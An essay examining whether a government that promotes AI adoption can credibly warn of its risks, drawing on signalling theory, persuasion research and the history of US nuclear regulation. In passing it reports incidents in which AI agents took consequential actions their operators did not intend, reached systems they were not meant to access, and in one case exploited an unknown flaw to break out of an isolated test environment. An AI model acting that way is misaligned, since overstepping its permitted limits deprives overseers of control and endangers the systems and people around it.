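# Can a government that promotes AI adoption also communicate AI risk credibly?

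## What governments promote, what they warn of, and what makes a warning credible

Governments in many countries encourage their citizens, firms and public offices to use artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these governments also test AI systems for dangerous abilities, publish the results and warn of what could go wrong. Governments have spoken before about risks in areas where they had a stake, such as nuclear power, food and vaccines. The practice is newer in AI, where the first state body for testing advanced systems grew out of a summit that Britain held in 2023.

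Hardly anyone can check the dangers of an AI system themselves. A hospital manager choosing a diagnostic tool has to rely on others, and a government is one of the few sources with the money, technical staff and access to AI companies needed for serious testing. But the same government may have told the hospital to adopt AI, so the manager has to decide how much to trust what it says about the risks.

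### How governments promote AI

A promoting body is a part of government whose task is to spread the use of a technology or help its industry grow. For AI, such bodies use a fairly standard set of tools, usually starting with a national strategy that sets a numerical target. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched one, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026, which aims to raise the share of Canadian businesses that use AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) reports that only about 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian firms have adopted AI, against 26% in Germany, and blames low literacy and low trust. The strategy says of Canadians and AI, "To use it, they need to trust it," but they split almost evenly on whether AI is good for society (34%) or harmful (36%), and half regard it as a threat to humanity.

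Governments also promote AI by buying it. The General Services Administration, which purchases for US federal agencies, negotiated a 50% discount on their use of OpenAI's ChatGPT. There is no access fee or minimum order, so an office can try the product without setting aside a budget for it. The agreement runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. California announced similar terms for its state and local agencies on 4 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*).

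Britain is also helping data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. It has designated five "AI Growth Zones", where data centres will get faster connections to the electricity grid and lower energy bills. Each zone must be able to support more than 500 megawatts of capacity, a quarter of the country's current total, according to figures in *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). The Cabinet Office's press release *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) presents support for more than 3,400 jobs as the headline benefit of one Scottish zone. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, call the number of jobs in data centres "relatively modest" and cite a £10 billion campus in Northumberland that is expected to directly create 400 permanent jobs on site. The two figures don't contradict each other,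 because they concern different places and "support" is a looser word than "create", but a reader who saw only the press release would get a more optimistic impression.

Some governments sign agreements directly with AI companies. Chile's agreement with OpenAI, which Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* on 17 November, is not binding and commits nobody to any sum of money. The parties will work out the details later. Its immediate value is probably the announcement itself. Talking about AI's benefits is also a way to promote it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists "actively communicating the potential benefits of AI" among the duties of strong leadership in its guide *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, which also gives advice on safeguards.

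### How governments warn of AI

A warning body is an organisation, inside or outside government, whose job is to assess a technology's dangers and tell others about them. Britain has the AI Security Institute, the US Commerce Department has an AI centre, and Canada's strategy includes a larger AI Safety Institute that will evaluate models openly.

The most technical form of warning is the test report. In a recent report, the AI Security Institute compared closed and open-weight AI models on computer security tasks. Companies keep closed models on their own servers, where they can monitor use and cut off abusers, while anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been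 six to ten months. The report gives no instructions, but it works as a warning because defenders can use it to estimate roughly how long they have before an ability found only in closed models becomes available in open-weight models, where nobody can police its use.

An incident notice reports something that has already gone wrong. In 2026 the British institute issued one about its own testing, during which an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) took consequential actions that its operators had not intended. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated, and published the results.

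Ministers warn too, usually in broader terms. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Britain's minister for AI described that incident and others from OpenAI and Anthropic (Narayan, 2026). In one of the others, an agent had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. The minister also reported a test result from May, which found that the length of the computer-security tasks that leading models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown more than fivefold a year. Most recent models had exceeded that trend. On 30 November, the prime minister warned about AI that improves itself without human control in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

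### The dual mandate

A dual mandate is a duty on one body both to promote a technology and to protect people from it. The duty can come from a statute or from the way ministers divide up their work. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, issued both the good news from Lanarkshire on 18 August 2026 and the statement on AI incidents twenty days later.

In the September statement, Narayan both promoted AI and warned about it. The minister began with economic growth, medical breakthroughs and the government's wish that Britain "seize that opportunity", then warned that if AI's abilities outrun the means of controlling them, the result could be a significant risk to public safety and national security. Narayan also said that existing security practice, together with thorough monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". That may well be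 right, since the minister listed misconfigured test environments and safeguards that testers had lowered on purpose. But readers can't tell from that sentence alone whether it reports a technical finding or expresses the minister's hope. The reassurance suits a government that wants firms to adopt AI, which is a reason to doubt it, but the minister also acknowledged an incident at the government's own institute, which is a reason for trust.

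There is a case for letting one body both promote AI and warn of its risks. People deciding whether to use a tool need to hear about its benefits and dangers together, and officials who use AI themselves learn where it fails. In its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, a handbook for civil servants, the UK Government (2025) urged them to be open to AI and, in the same passage, told them that older technology sometimes works better. A body with no interest in adoption might not have thought to give this sensible advice.

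The case against is that promoting AI and warning of its risks compete for the same people's attention, and promotion has the advantage. The Government of Canada's list of expected outcomes from its strategy gives a percentage and a year for business adoption, but neither for protection from AI risks, which comes first in the list. A minister who misses the adoption target will have to explain the shortfall, while warnings that a minister should have given but didn't are hard to count.

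Food-safety agencies divide the work on a danger into three parts, and the same division helps show where promoting AI can do harm. Risk assessment is estimating the danger, such as how likely an agent is to break out of its test environment and how bad that would be. Risk management is deciding what to do about it, for instance by requiring stronger isolation, paying for an emergency response team or accepting the risk. Risk communication is telling people about it. A government's hopes for AI belong in risk management, because choosing sensibly between precautions requires weighing the benefits lost to each, but not in the assessment, because a country's need for growth doesn't make an agent less likely to escape. People outside government mostly see only the communication, and have to guess whether those hopes influenced the estimate behind it.

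### Credibility, trustworthiness and three questions

Credibility is the degree to which an audience believes a source on a given matter. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the source deserves belief, because it knows the matter and reports it honestly. The two often go together, but a source can have one without the other. The New York financier Bernard Madoff had credibility without trustworthiness, since investors believed him for years while he made up the profits on their accounts. Harry Markopolos, an analyst who had worked out that the profits could not be real, was trustworthy on this matter but lacked credibility with the US financial regulator. He began taking it the evidence in 2000 and failed to convince it. The fraud came to light in December 2008, after Madoff confessed.

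The words "on this matter" are necessary in both definitions because a testing institute may deserve full belief about what a model can do to a computer network but very little about how AI will affect wages.

With these terms the question of whether a government that promotes AI can also warn of it credibly breaks into three.

Whether a government that promotes AI finds out the truth about its dangers depends on budgets, skilled staff, access to models that companies have not yet released, and whether testers are allowed to investigate questions whose answers could be unwelcome. It also depends on whether the government keeps up with changes in AI. In February 2025 the UK Government told its civil servants that AI systems "lack reasoning and contextual awareness". Nineteen months later Narayan told Parliament that leading models could complete long and complex tasks with little or no human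 intervention. An official who still relied on the older description would underestimate what an agent might do, even if nobody had misled them.

A warning's credibility depends partly on whether the government reports what it finds. Officials can lie, but they can also delay a report, leave out one result in ten, or surround a finding with so much reassurance that readers miss it. The Canadian view that trust leads to adoption gives governments reasons both to disclose risks and to withhold them. A government that needs the public's trust for the next eight years has good reason to be frank, since discovery of a concealed danger would do it serious harm, but one that needs better adoption figures by next spring has a reason to keep quiet.

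Whether people believe what a government says about AI risk depends partly on what they can check and what they already think. The head of security at a bank can compare an official test with the bank's own, while a parent has to rely mostly on an impression of who is speaking and why. The half of Canadians who regard AI as a threat to humanity will probably find an official warning easier to accept than an official reassurance.

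A government is trustworthy about AI risk if it finds out what the risks are and tells the public, and credible if the public believes it. Finding out, telling and being believed need separate treatment because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. More money for testing improves what a government knows but leaves it as free as before to withhold the results. Moving the testers into a separate building under a separate head might make the public more likely to believe its warnings without improving any of the tests.

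### What wrong belief costs

A calculation shows what is at stake when people disbelieve a government that is telling the truth. Suppose a tool gives its user a benefit worth 10 and carries some chance of a harm worth 1,000. Using it makes sense as long as the chance of harm is below 1% (10 divided by 1,000).

Suppose a user guesses that the chance of harm is 3% and so avoids the tool. Government testers find that the chance is 0.1%, and officials say so. If the user believes them and adopts the tool, the average gain is 9, which is the benefit of 10 less an expected harm of 1. If the user doesn't believe them, that gain is lost. Now suppose the user guesses 0.1%, the testers find 3%, and officials issue a warning. A user who ignores the warning and adopts the tool loses 20 on average, because the expected harm is 30 and the benefit is 10.

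The numbers are invented, and which error is worse depends on them. If the benefit were 25, the refusal would mean a loss of 24, while ignoring the warning would mean a loss of only 5. So there is no general rule that a government should prefer one error to the other, even the more cautious one.

In August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on running AI agents securely. A firm that ignores it puts itself at risk, along with people who had no part in that decision. In the incidents Narayan described, agents reached systems they were not meant to access, and the affected organisations had met their own countries' security standards.

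Refusing an AI tool can also harm people other than those who refuse it. In the foreword to the Canadian government's strategy, the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, praises a children's heart specialist in Halifax who built an AI application to diagnose heart murmurs in newborns. It could spare anxious parents many months of waiting for a specialist. If the tool is sound and parents refuse it because they no longer believe official assurances, their babies wait longer unnecessarily. If it is not sound, parents who believe the assurance come to harm, just as if they had ignored a true warning. Solomon gives no error rate for the application, so parents who hesitate are not being unreasonable.

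## How audiences read a warning from an interested source

A parent in Halifax who hears Solomon praise the heart-murmur application can assume that the minister knows more about it than most parents do. The parent also knows that Solomon's job is to get more Canadians using AI. If the minister told hospitals to stop using the application, the parent would have good reason to listen, since ministers rarely speak against their own programmes. Such a warning would be a statement against interest, a message that works against its source's known aims.

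When a minister who promotes AI warns about its risks, the warning deserves extra belief, while the same minister's praise for AI deserves less. How much more or less depends on how often the minister would say the same thing if the facts were different.

### What a warning and a silence are worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular danger from an AI system is serious. To revise that figure after a warning, the listener needs a rough idea of how often the source warns when a danger is serious and how often it warns when a danger is not serious.

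Suppose 200 of 1,000 suspected dangers are serious. A neutral body warns about 90% of the serious ones and 10% of the others, so it gives 180 true warnings and 80 false ones. Of its 260 warnings, 69% are true. It says nothing about the other 740 dangers, and only 20 of those (3%) are serious.

A government body that promotes AI would rather not warn about its dangers. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 possible dangers are serious, and that the body warns about 40% of the serious ones and 2% of the others. It would then give 80 true warnings and 16 false ones, so a listener who hears a warning should be 83% sure that the danger is serious. But the body would also stay silent about 120 serious dangers, so its silence should lower the listener's belief that a danger is serious only from 20% to 13%.

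| Source | Warns if serious | Warns if not serious | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral body | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Reluctant promoter | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |
| Promoter suspected of another aim | 40% | 20% | 33% | 16% |

"No warning" here means either silence or open reassurance. The promoter's warning is stronger evidence of danger because it is 20 times more likely in serious cases than in harmless ones, while the neutral body's is 9 times more likely. This advantage disappears if people believe the promoter warns in more than about 4.4% of harmless cases.

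The more useful source depends on the listener's decision. A hospital that would withdraw a tool only if it were 75% sure of serious danger would keep using it after a warning from the neutral body, but would stop after one from the promoter. A school that would adopt a tool only if the chance of serious danger were below 5% could rely on the neutral body's silence but not on the promoter's. This is awkward for a government that wants more people to use AI, because it most needs people to believe its reassurances, and a promoter's reassurance is weak evidence of safety. A promoter's silence also does little to offset someone else's warning. If the neutral body warns and the promoter doesn't, and the two have judged independently, the listener's belief in serious danger falls only from 69% to 58%.

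The bottom row of the table covers listeners who suspect that the promoter's warnings serve another aim. Officials might warn to win a larger budget, to justify keeping out a foreign competitor, or to praise a technology by calling it dangerously powerful. If listeners think the promoter warns in 20% of harmless cases, its warning raises their belief in the risk only from 20% to 33%. A listener who considers the two views of the promoter equally likely ends up at 48%.

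So a listener has to know both that a source has an interest and which way that interest pushes the particular message. When Britain's prime minister warned in November about AI that improves itself, listeners who assumed that a government seeking growth would be reluctant to frighten investors had reason to take the warning very seriously. Equally careful listeners had much less reason to do so if they thought the speech was meant to win support for a policy already chosen.

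### Cheap talk

The percentages in the example were assumptions. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a biased source would choose to say if its audience knew about the bias. They studied cheap talk, which means messages that take no money or effort to send and that the receiver cannot check. Much official reassurance is close to this, at least for people who cannot test the claims themselves.

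Suppose a technology's safety, s, is equally likely to be any number from 0 (very dangerous) to 1 (entirely safe). An agency learns s and sends the public a message. The public then chooses how freely to use the technology, a, and wants a to equal s. Its loss is (a − s)², so large mistakes are far worse than small ones. The agency's loss is (a − s − b)², because it wants people to act as if the technology were safer than it is by an amount b, the agency's bias.

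The agency can't credibly report exact figures under this arrangement. If b is 0.05 and the true safety is 0.60, an agency whose audience believed its figures would report 0.65. An audience that expected this would subtract 0.05, the agency would then add 0.10, and so on. The agency can credibly report a range if the ranges are wide, because it could exaggerate only by naming the next range up, which would make people more confident than even the agency wants.

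Each range is longer than the one below it by four times the agency's bias, b. An audience that hears a range will act on its midpoint. At the cut t between two neighbouring ranges, the agency must find both messages equally good, or it would move some cases from one range into the other. Its preferred response at the cut, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has length L and the upper range has length M, the midpoints are t − L/2 and t + M/2, and the halfway point is t + (M − L)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives M = L + 4b.

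With b = 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1 if the lowest has length 0.13, which puts the cuts at 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth would require the lowest range to have negative length, so the agency can credibly send at most three messages. One might call them "dangerous", "doubtful" and "safe". "Dangerous" covers a narrow band at the bottom, while "safe" covers more than half of all possible cases, so bad news is more precise than good news. The agency can credibly send two different messages only if b is below 0.25. At or above that level, nothing it says conveys any information.

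In *Lecture 4*, given at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the economist Alexander Wolitzky (2024) gives an intuition for why bad news is precise. A source that everyone knows to be biased upwards can credibly "confess" to the worst, because it would have no reason to make that up. In the model, the agency's bias also hurts the agency itself. With three messages, the public's average loss is 0.016, against 0.083 if it learned nothing. The agency's average loss is 0.018, but it would be only 0.0025 if the agency could bind itself to report the exact truth. A promoter would therefore gain from giving up its freedom to distort the facts, if it could prove that it had done so.

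Even a source that wants only a sale can sometimes be believed. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who doesn't mind which of two goods the buyer takes can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a government that wanted people to use AI but favoured no product could credibly say which of two tools was safer. It could not do this if one of them came from a national champion. An audience with two biased advisers may even learn the whole truth if it responds to any disagreement between them with an action both dislike, such as refusing to adopt when both want adoption.

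Laboratory subjects reveal less as their interests move away from the receiver's, but they often reveal more than the theory predicts, according to the review of earlier work in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). The study also had eight AI language models play the sender. Most of them stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the stated numbers fell within 0.002 of that sum, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. Unlike the students and language models in these games, officials have careers to protect, so they may be less forthcoming.

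The result also depends on the agency already knowing the truth. In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, Pei (2015) assumes instead that the sender must spend resources to learn it. The sender then passes on everything it has learned, and the usual pattern can reverse, so that a source biased upwards gives more precise information when it recommends a larger action. For AI, this would mean more precise information when the news is good than when it is bad. An agency could report everything it found and still leave the public badly informed through its choice of which tests to fund, and readers would not detect this by looking for evasive wording.

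The agency in Crawford and Sobel's model also speaks only once. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) covers senders and receivers who meet repeatedly and care about the future. In the best case, the receiver's average loss stays below about 0.017 however large the bias is, close to the 0.016 loss with a mildly biased source in a single exchange. The bias limit of 0.25 therefore matters most for sources that won't face the same audience again or don't care about the future.

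### Experiments on speakers with something to gain

Psychologists were testing how listeners treat interested speakers well before economists built these models. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students an argument about the powers of courts and prosecutors, attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal had almost no influence when arguing that prosecutors should have less power. But when the criminal argued for stronger law enforcement, with nothing to gain from it, he persuaded students well despite his low standing, as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* also recounts.

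A speaker can be biased in more than one way, however, and Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated two of these biases in 1978. Wood described the experiment in a thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978). Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that the lawyer had earlier worked with environmental interests, others that the lawyer had worked with industry. The researchers also varied the audience for the speech, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism.

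When a lawyer with an environmental past gave a pro-environment speech, participants suspected knowledge bias, meaning that the source sees only part of the truth. They thought this lawyer was sincere but less likely to be right. When a lawyer gave the speech to environmentalists, participants suspected reporting bias, meaning that the source knows the truth but will not say it, and they thought this lawyer was insincere. Both suspicions made the speech less persuasive than when the lawyer's past or audience suggested the opposite position.

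Audiences may suspect that a government source has a skewed view of AI or that the source isn't free to speak, and the two suspicions call for different answers. An official who has spent ten years helping firms adopt AI may sincerely believe it is safe, having seen mostly the projects that worked, so proving the official's sincerity won't resolve the first suspicion. A tester whose report needs a minister's approval may know exactly what is wrong with a model, but more expertise won't help if the audience doubts that the tester is free to say so.

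The 1978 experiment also helps address the rival explanation that people find bad news more believable whoever delivers it. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes an experiment by Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich in which people were, on average, more inclined to trust a message that a food colouring was harmful than one that it was safe. A promoter's warning might benefit from this tendency even if nobody considered the promoter's motives. But in the 1978 experiment, the mayoral candidate took the same side in every version of the story. Participants' reactions changed because the candidate's past and audience changed, so motives have some effect of their own.

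Most earlier and later studies agree. Wood lists several in which speakers who defied expectations seemed more honest or expert and changed more minds, but notes that the effect sometimes failed to appear. In one of them, a 1968 study by Gary Koeske and William Crano, a speaker who took the expected position lost a little credibility but was still as persuasive as one about whom listeners had no expectations. If that is typical, people discount a promoter's reassurance less than they should under Bayes' rule. Wood also argued that surprise helps a speaker only up to a point. When a message is very far from what listeners already think, they may refuse to believe that the facts forced the speaker into it, and look for another motive. For example, an AI enthusiast who hears a minister for AI call for a halt might conclude that lobbyists had influenced the minister.

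Listeners can also adjust for a source's bias without dismissing the source. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) ran five experiments in which people valued used cars using estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral parties. The results fitted a model in which a source's mechanical expertise determined how much weight people gave its estimate, while its bias led them to shift the estimate up or down. This is the sensible way to treat a good mechanic who is the seller's friend, but it requires knowing about the friendship.

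It is harder to establish whether people also reward a source for defying its reputation in real disputes. In the survey behind *The determinants of trust and credibility in environmental risk communication*, Peters, Covello and McCallum (1997) found that trust in a source was associated with the impressions that it knew its subject, was open and honest, and cared. The impression that mattered most was concern and care for industry, commitment for government, and knowledge and expertise for citizens' groups. The researchers interpreted this to mean that a source gains most by defying the worst thing people believe about its kind. If so, a government would gain more from staying with a problem than from another display of technical skill. A survey taken at one time can't confirm this, though, because people's existing trust in a company may lead them to believe that it cares.

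Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources, but came to accept it as they gradually stopped connecting the content with its source. A promoter's reassurance may therefore be more persuasive after a month than on the day it is given. By the same reasoning, a promoter's warning may lose the extra force it had from going against the promoter's interest, once people remember the danger but forget who warned them.

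In most of these experiments, the researchers told participants in a sentence or two what the speaker stood to gain. Readers of a government statement get no such explanation, and a government has many aims at once. Narayan's statement in September, for example, served growth, public safety and the reputation of the government's own testers. The participants also judged a single message from a stranger on a matter in which they had no stake, whereas a bank's head of security can compare years of official advice with what happened. The experiments show that people take motives into account when the motives are plain, but they can't show how many people know which department an AI testing institute belongs to, or how people respond to an institute's tenth warning.

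### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

Researchers have long argued about how trust changes over a series of messages, a debate that began with nuclear power. Slovic (1993) wrote in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is "typically created rather slowly, but it can be destroyed in an instant". Slovic and colleagues had asked participants how far each of 45 invented news items about the running of a nuclear plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Eiser and White later reanalysed the answers and found that, on a scale from −7 to +7, the bad items lowered trust by 4.73 on average and the good ones raised it by 3.07. News of falsified records was among the most damaging, while news that a local board had the authority to close the plant raised trust the most.

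Part of this asymmetry is reasonable. Honest and dishonest managers both keep decent records on most days, so decent records are weak evidence of honesty, but only dishonest managers falsify them. The same reasoning explains why a promoter's warnings deserve so much belief and why a promoter caught hiding a danger should lose a great deal of trust at once. In each case, the promoter has done something that one kind of source does far more often than another.

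But the participants may already have disliked nuclear power, and so found the bad news easier to believe. Poortinga and Pidgeon tested this in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004) with a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Overall, bad news again had more effect than good news. But people clearly for or against the food mostly interpreted events to fit their existing views, and bad news had a greater effect only among people in the middle.

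*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) also found, in two surveys, that people's reactions depended both on whether news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. When Eiser and White moved the same 12 events from the nuclear industry to the pharmaceutical industry, which their participants liked better, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Eiser and two colleagues happened to survey people living near a British nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. When they surveyed the same people again afterwards, opinion had moved modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

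On this evidence, Slovic's rule holds best for people who haven't made up their minds. In Canada, that would be the 30% who called AI neither good nor harmful for society. Concealing a failure would probably hurt a government's standing most with this group, because supporters would tend to excuse it and opponents would have expected it.

Trust also depends on what kind of mistake an agency makes and whether it admits it. Eiser and White described another experiment in which people judged nuclear managers who had either raised an alarm or not, rightly or wrongly, and had either told the public or kept quiet. Openness and caution significantly increased trust in the managers, but being right did not. Managers who shut the plant and warned residents because of a sensor that turned out to be faulty gained more trust than those who openly reported a real danger. Trust was badly damaged only when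 managers missed a danger and then concealed it. Managers who publicly admitted ignoring corrosion that led to a toxic leak lost much less trust.

These findings are encouraging for a government that would rather warn too early than too late, and they are consistent with the decision of Britain's AI Security Institute to publish an account of its own testing incident. But Eiser and White called them preliminary and brought up the boy who cried wolf, and each participant considered only isolated events. One false alarm is evidence that an agency is willing to warn, but twenty suggest that it warns whether or not there is a danger. Its warnings will then influence people about as little as those in the bottom row of the table.

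In one smaller result, news of a good policy raised trust about twice as much as news of a single good deed (1.69 against 0.83 on a scale from −3 to +3), perhaps because a policy applies to many future occasions. A standing rule that testers publish their results may therefore raise trust in an institute more than one frank report would. In another, people lost some trust in doctors generally when a particular doctor wrongly declared a situation safe. A ministry that promotes AI and hides a danger could similarly reduce the credibility of a body that warns about AI, even if that body had nothing to do with it.

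### Critical trust

*Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2003) compared attitudes to the British government's handling of five risks and found that people's answers varied along two independent dimensions. One was general trust, which combined competence, care, fairness and openness. The other was scepticism about how the government makes and carries out its policies. A person could therefore be high on both, relying on a regulator while doubting its account of itself. Poortinga and Pidgeon argued that a society may often be better off with critical but involved citizens than with fully trusting ones. *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls, 2007) later developed this idea into a model of "critical trust".

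Critical trust is especially suited to an interested source. A citizen who believed everything a promoter said would go from a 20% belief in serious danger to almost none after a reassurance, when the example above justifies only a fall to 13%. One who dismissed everything would ignore the warnings, which are the promoter's most informative messages. The critical citizen acts on the warnings and asks to see the evidence for the reassurances. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust*, a paper on Britain's public debate about genetically modified crops, describes a shift towards this kind of attitude, with scepticism increasingly replacing deference to official judgements.

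One objection is that a scale that measures scepticism can't distinguish people who weigh each claim from people who are suspicious of everything, and those who are suspicious of everything will ignore a true warning. Another is that scepticism takes time, some technical knowledge and access to evidence, so a government that relied on critical citizens would be relying mostly on universities, journalists and campaign groups to do the checking for everyone else.

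Distrust doesn't produce such checking. A SciPod (2023) summary of research on trust in the nuclear sector gives Spain as an example. Spaniards deeply mistrusted their state institutions, yet organised public scrutiny of the industry remained weak. Politicians mostly used nuclear questions to attack each other, which left little room for factual argument.

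## Nuclear power: agencies that promoted and regulated in the United States and Japan

Congress, state governors, government scientists and campaign groups all scrutinised the American nuclear industry. For twenty years they aimed much of their criticism at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to both promote nuclear power and protect people from it. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012. Both countries eventually separated the two duties, which allows a comparison of what officials told the public before and after.

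### One commission, two duties

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make weapons, and gave the government a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private firms. Officials worried less about running short of energy than about falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* by Walker and Wellock (2010), historians at the agency that now regulates American reactors. The 1954 act required the AEC both to encourage "widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from radiation.

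The AEC regarded promotion as more urgent than safety, though not more important. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress, kept threatening to make it build plants itself if private firms held back. Safety questions were largely matters of judgement, and officials found it easier to assume that science would eventually answer them than that companies would build reactors. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, said the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth.

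This affected the AEC's public statements in a dispute the following year. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it burns, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June 1956 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although his agency had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the experts' doubts.

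The AEC offered the Joint Committee a copy of the experts' report only if it stayed confidential, and refused to give one to the governor of Michigan. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one for a "conditional" permit, with Murray against. One of the majority admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit until they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

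Congress responded in 1957 by giving the expert committee a legal basis, requiring publication of its reports on licence applications, and ordering public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes. *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker's (1984) history of the AEC's early regulation, recounts that the agency's general manager, Kenneth Fields, feared among other things that experts would write less candidly for publication. That worry is reasonable for any testing body, but in the Detroit case the governor of Michigan, where the reactor was to be built, could not read the experts' candid report. The Joint Committee's staff also considered splitting the AEC in two, but advised against it mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people.

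### The accident study of 1957

While considering whether the government should insure reactor owners, the Joint Committee asked how much harm a serious accident could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in a report known by its document number, WASH-740. The laboratory's scientists considered a hypothetical reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about 30 miles from a major city. In their worst case, half of the reactor's fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms) escaped into the air, which could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

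The scientists found the likelihood of such an accident much harder to estimate. Some of the experts they consulted refused to give a figure because people might mistake it for knowledge. Others put the yearly chance of a major release between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor. Brookhaven used the most pessimistic figure to estimate the risk to an individual. With 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, there would be an average of 3 deaths a year (100 × 1/100,000 × 3,000). In a population of about 170 million, each person would have roughly one chance in 50 million of dying this way each year, compared with one in 5,000 for car accidents. The most optimistic estimate would have made the nuclear risk another 10,000 times smaller. The car figure was based on actual deaths, while the nuclear figure was based on opinions that Brookhaven itself described as having "no demonstrable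 basis in fact".

The AEC's commissioners agreed to stress that the accidents in Brookhaven's study were hypothetical. Strauss then told the Joint Committee that experts thought a major accident exceedingly unlikely, and that the study showed why Congress should pass the insurance bill. General Electric warned that without the bill it would stop work on a large plant near Chicago. Congress passed the bill that summer, adding $500 million of government cover to the $60 million that private insurers would offer for each reactor. The total was 8% of Brookhaven's worst estimate of property damage.

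Publishing WASH-740 was partly against the AEC's interest, since opponents of nuclear power quoted it for years. But its frightening figures also strengthened the case for a law that the AEC and the industry badly wanted, so publication was weaker evidence of the AEC's frankness than it may have seemed in 1957.

### The unpublished update

In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for a new version, hoping that better safety systems would produce more reassuring figures. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, had warned that they might not, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016). Reactors had grown, so each one held more radioactive material, and there was still too little research to justify more optimistic assumptions. Pittman's warning proved correct, as the new worst-case estimate was perhaps 45,000 deaths.

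The AEC tried to put this number in context by showing how unlikely the accident was. One contractor calculated from the limited operating records that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation. With the 1,000 reactors that planners imagined, that could mean two accidents a year. A second method, which combined failure data with judgement, put the rate between one in 100 million years and one in 10 quadrillion years. The regulatory staff decided that the estimates were useless, as Wellock (2021) describes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, and the AEC did not publish the update.

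WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, calls the AEC's withholding of the later study a cover-up. The AEC did not hide the result from everyone, since it told the Joint Committee that the study found larger consequences because the plants were larger. It also had real doubts about the work. But Bartel, in a booklet for the present regulator, lists both the study's flaws and the possible effect on public relations as reasons for withholding it. The AEC had published the 1957 study with likelihoods that were just as unreliable, so unreliable numbers alone can't explain why it withheld the later one.

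The AEC refused requests for the update from anti-nuclear groups and then from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, promising him an entirely new study instead. It released the update in 1973, after a lawyer for its opponents threatened to sue. The public then learned both that an accident might kill 45,000 people and that the government had withheld that estimate for eight years.

### The emergency cooling tests

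A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive decay continues. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more water before the fuel melts. Until the mid-1960s the AEC could say that even if this system failed, the containment building would keep the radioactivity in. Then its experts realised that melted fuel in the new, larger reactors might break through the building. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested.

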